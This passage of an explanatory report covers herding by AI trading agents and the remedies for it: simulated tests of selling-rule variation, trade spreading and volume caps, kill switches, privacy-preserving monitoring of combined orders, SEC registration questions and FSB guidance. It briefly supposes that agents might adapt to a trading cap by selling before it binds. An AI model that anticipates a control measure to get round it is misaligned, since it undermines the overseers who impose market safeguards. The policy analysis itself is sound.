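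In 2010 the exchanges chose the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades after the event, so buyers could not have known it in advance. They later set fixed thresholds, including 30% for events that affected at least 20 securities. When Knight Capital's system failed in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks that had moved that far, and Knight bore the cost of the rest. Firms have more reason to check their software when they expect to pay for their mistakes.

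### Markets without the same brakes

The main currency market has no market-wide trading halt, because trading is spread across many banks and platforms. When the pound plunged in October 2016, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused its pound futures. The Bank for International Settlements found that the pause may have contributed to buyers withdrawing elsewhere, because dealers used the futures price as a guide.

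Crypto exchanges also lack a common halt, and they trade around the clock. This could start to affect ordinary shares, because some firms now offer tokens that represent shares and trade on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for US securities firms, warns that if the rules differ, stock exchanges could halt while panic selling continues in decentralised markets. Its members compete with these newer platforms, but the pound's fall supports its concern about halting only one of two connected markets.

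Outside finance, safeguards mostly depend on each program's owner, who can't make other owners adopt them. A bookseller can set a maximum price for its pricing program. Programs that call a cloud service can wait a random time before retrying a failed request, and longer after each failure, so that they don't all retry at once.

### Kohli's tests of remedies

Halts begin after prices have fallen. Kohli also tested ways to keep AI agents from selling together. The simulated agents managed 5% of the market, and each test used the same clients, share returns and opinions with and without the remedy. The table shows the change in tail losses, which are the agents' own effect on the index over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

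| Remedy | Change in tail losses | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | ±5 |
| Advice that depends more on the client's circumstances | +6% | ±3 |
| Random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% | ±4 |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Different parameters for each agent's selling rules | −52% | ±6 |
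| The last three together | −63% | ±4 |

Varying the parameters works because it breaks up one large sale. Suppose 1,000 agents each sell ten shares when volatility passes 20%. A rise from 19% to 21% then triggers the sale of 10,000 shares at once. If the agents' thresholds are spread evenly between 15% and 25%, the same rise triggers the sale of only 2,000, though some agents will have sold earlier. A jump from below 15% to above 25% would still trigger every agent, so the method helps most when volatility rises gradually.

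Spreading trades gives other investors time to buy, but part of its measured benefit arises because the price fall is measured after five days, when an order spread over ten days is only half finished. Under the simulation's price rule, and starting from a balanced market, ten-day spreading makes the five-day fall about a third smaller but the eventual fall only about a tenth smaller. Kohli found a 36% reduction for ten-day spreading.

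The replay of the 2020 crash avoids this problem because it measures the fall from peak to trough. With all three remedies, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by 2.52 percentage points instead of 8.58. That is a large improvement, but the lower figure has a margin of error of 2.63 points.

The cap limits the agents' trading directly. Once their combined trades reached 20% of a day's normal volume, it held them to 10%. Used alone, it was active on 14.6% of days. A tighter version reduced tail losses by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of days. With the other two remedies in place, the original cap was active on only 0.7% of days, or about two trading days a year.

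The best remedy also depends on the selling rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the agents' parameters cut tail losses by 65%, while spreading trades over time cut them by 19%. The agents all respond to the same volatility, and selling more slowly doesn't change it. When every agent instead cut its holdings after a loss, spreading trades cut tail losses by 34%, and varying the parameters had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reached their loss limits at different times, and the main problem was the size of each sudden sale.

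Using more AI providers didn't help, because switching models changed which shares an agent preferred but not its selling rules. Randomly varying agents' opinions made matters worse. At the strongest setting, agents traded more than ten times as much, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. The three successful remedies had no measurable cost to clients overall.

All these results depend on the assumption that agents don't adapt to the remedies. An agent that expected the cap to bind might sell before it did, which would be another form of the magnet effect. Kohli also applied each remedy to every agent at once, so the tests can't show whether a firm would gain by adopting one alone.

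### When a mix of models would still help

Kohli's earlier test showed that model diversity protects a market when false information reaches only one provider. When the false information reaches every provider, diversity doesn't help, but the three remedies for automatic selling reduced the fall in the index from 1.22% to 0.64%.

A mix of models could also matter more if the models set the selling rules themselves. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, for example, a market split between the DeepSeek-based agents and the calmer ones based on GPT-5.6 Luna should fall less than a market with only DeepSeek-based agents. Kohli's test could not detect this benefit.

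Kohli recommends diversity as a defence against crowding in individual shares too, but the evidence is modest. Among agents with strong opinions, having ten equal providers reduced the distortion in relative share prices by about 5%. Making advice more personal reduced it by 15%. A regulator concerned about crowding might therefore achieve more by encouraging advice that reflects each client's needs than by increasing the number of providers.

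### Kill switches and joint tests

In June 2026 Breeden suggested studying whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England has not adopted such switches as policy.

A switch that stopped all trading would work like today's market-wide halt, except that officials could use it before prices fell 7%. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build, since exchanges would have to know which orders came from them. It could also backfire. If half the agents were selling and half were buying, it would remove both, and the people and simpler programs still selling would face fewer buyers.

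In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry and academic advisers said that agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some also worried that shutting down one system could block payments elsewhere. A kill switch for a trading program is therefore safer if the firm can still settle the trades it has already made.

Regulators could also look for dangerous combinations of agents before they reach the market. The Bank has already run exercises in which financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. Breeden said AI makes such exercises more important, and that simulations could explore whether agents' goals can include public policy aims. For example, an agent might avoid selling when there are few buyers, even if its owner does slightly worse as a result. Owners would have little reason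 to choose that goal unless their competitors had to do the same.

### Watching the combined order flow

A supervisor who sees one firm's trades can't tell whether others are selling too. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the price impact of trading. In tests on simulated economies, the index accounted for 56% of the variation in later tail losses, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and none for the concentration of providers. Since the test data came from the same model that inspired the index, the index would probably do less well in a real market.

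Firms would not have to reveal their clients' trades. Suppose three platforms have net trades of −40, +10 and −30. They add secret numbers of +25, −60 and +35, which sum to zero, and report −15, −50 and +5. The supervisor adds the reports and gets the correct total of −60 without learning any platform's figure. Kohli also adds random noise to the total to protect individual clients. With ten million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when the cap wasn't needed.

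The harder problem is deciding which trades to count. US regulators already collect records of share orders, but firms generally report them by the next morning, and the records don't identify the AI model behind an order. These records could help investigators reconstruct a crash, but a cap enforced in real time would need faster reports and a way to label agents.

### Registration and the letter to the SEC

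Registration could supply those labels. On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Their 13 questions also covered limits on order size and positions, approval of trades, record-keeping, herding, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

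The letter was a response to brokers that let customers connect outside agents to their accounts. Some brokers state in their disclosures that they don't supervise, monitor or audit these agents. The order checks described earlier still apply to the brokers, but these checks protect against an oversized order better than against thousands of customers receiving the same bad advice.

Registration would show regulators who runs the agents and which models they use, and would make somebody responsible for keeping records, but it would not stop registered agents from selling together. A licence could also require tests before an agent trades. It would raise costs for small developers, though, which could leave the market to the few large companies whose dominance worries regulators.

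The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, found no public reply by 13 August, and none appears to have been reported since. The lawmakers' letter also urged the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive technology, which the SEC withdrew in 2025. That proposal dealt mainly with conflicts of interest, so reviving it would not by itself address herding. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes agents that execute trades and invites firms' comments to inform later guidance.

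### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 practices for using AI. In its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB warned that shared models and data could lead firms to behave alike and worsen market stress. It suggested testing how agents interact before and after deployment, limiting their access to outside systems, and requiring human approval for large transactions.

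The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. It now calls for closer human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) confirms that the practices remain voluntary.

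Most of this guidance covers what a single firm can do, but a manager who approves a sale can't see how many other firms are approving similar sales. The FSB's triggers require approval only for riskier actions, which spares firms the burden of approving every one. But a cascade of many small, ordinary sales might not reach any firm's trigger.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The case against new rules is that existing rules already apply to AI agents. Some members of the Bank of England consortium said that long-standing principles, such as financial stability and consumer protection, apply whatever the technology. Some also asked whether AI creates market risks that earlier trading programs did not, though members noted that AI systems can respond unpredictably and operate at a larger scale.

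The argument for relying on existing rules is strong for brakes such as price bands. A price band works no matter who placed an order, while a rule for AI agents alone would miss the simple programs that caused much of the trouble in earlier crashes. It would also encourage arguments over what counts as AI. The argument is weaker for testing and monitoring, because existing checks mostly cover one order or one firm, and nobody can see in real time what all the agents are doing.

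New safeguards can also do harm. A trading halt prevents investors who urgently need cash from selling, and a cap can keep a client in a falling market. If officials use a kill switch on a false alarm, they may cause the panic they hoped to prevent. These harms would be easier to justify for measures that rarely take effect, such as Kohli's cap when combined with his other two remedies.

Firms are unlikely to solve the problem of shared models on their own. Suppose the best model earns each firm an extra 1% a year, but its popularity leads to a crash that costs every firm 20% once a decade, or about 2% a year on average. The firms would be better off together if they used a variety of models. But a firm that switches alone gives up the 1% without preventing the crash, and the shares it holds still lose value when the others sell. Kleinberg and Raghavan found the same incentive problem in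 hiring.

A regulator could force firms to use different models, but some might have to switch to less accurate ones, and this may not reduce the errors they share. Kohli's results suggest that it would be cheaper to let firms keep the best model and require variety in their selling rules. The requirement would have to set a range, because a single approved number would create the uniformity that the requirement is meant to prevent. Two clients with the same needs could then have different limits. If one sold after a 12% loss and the other after an 18% loss, their broker would have to explain why one did better.
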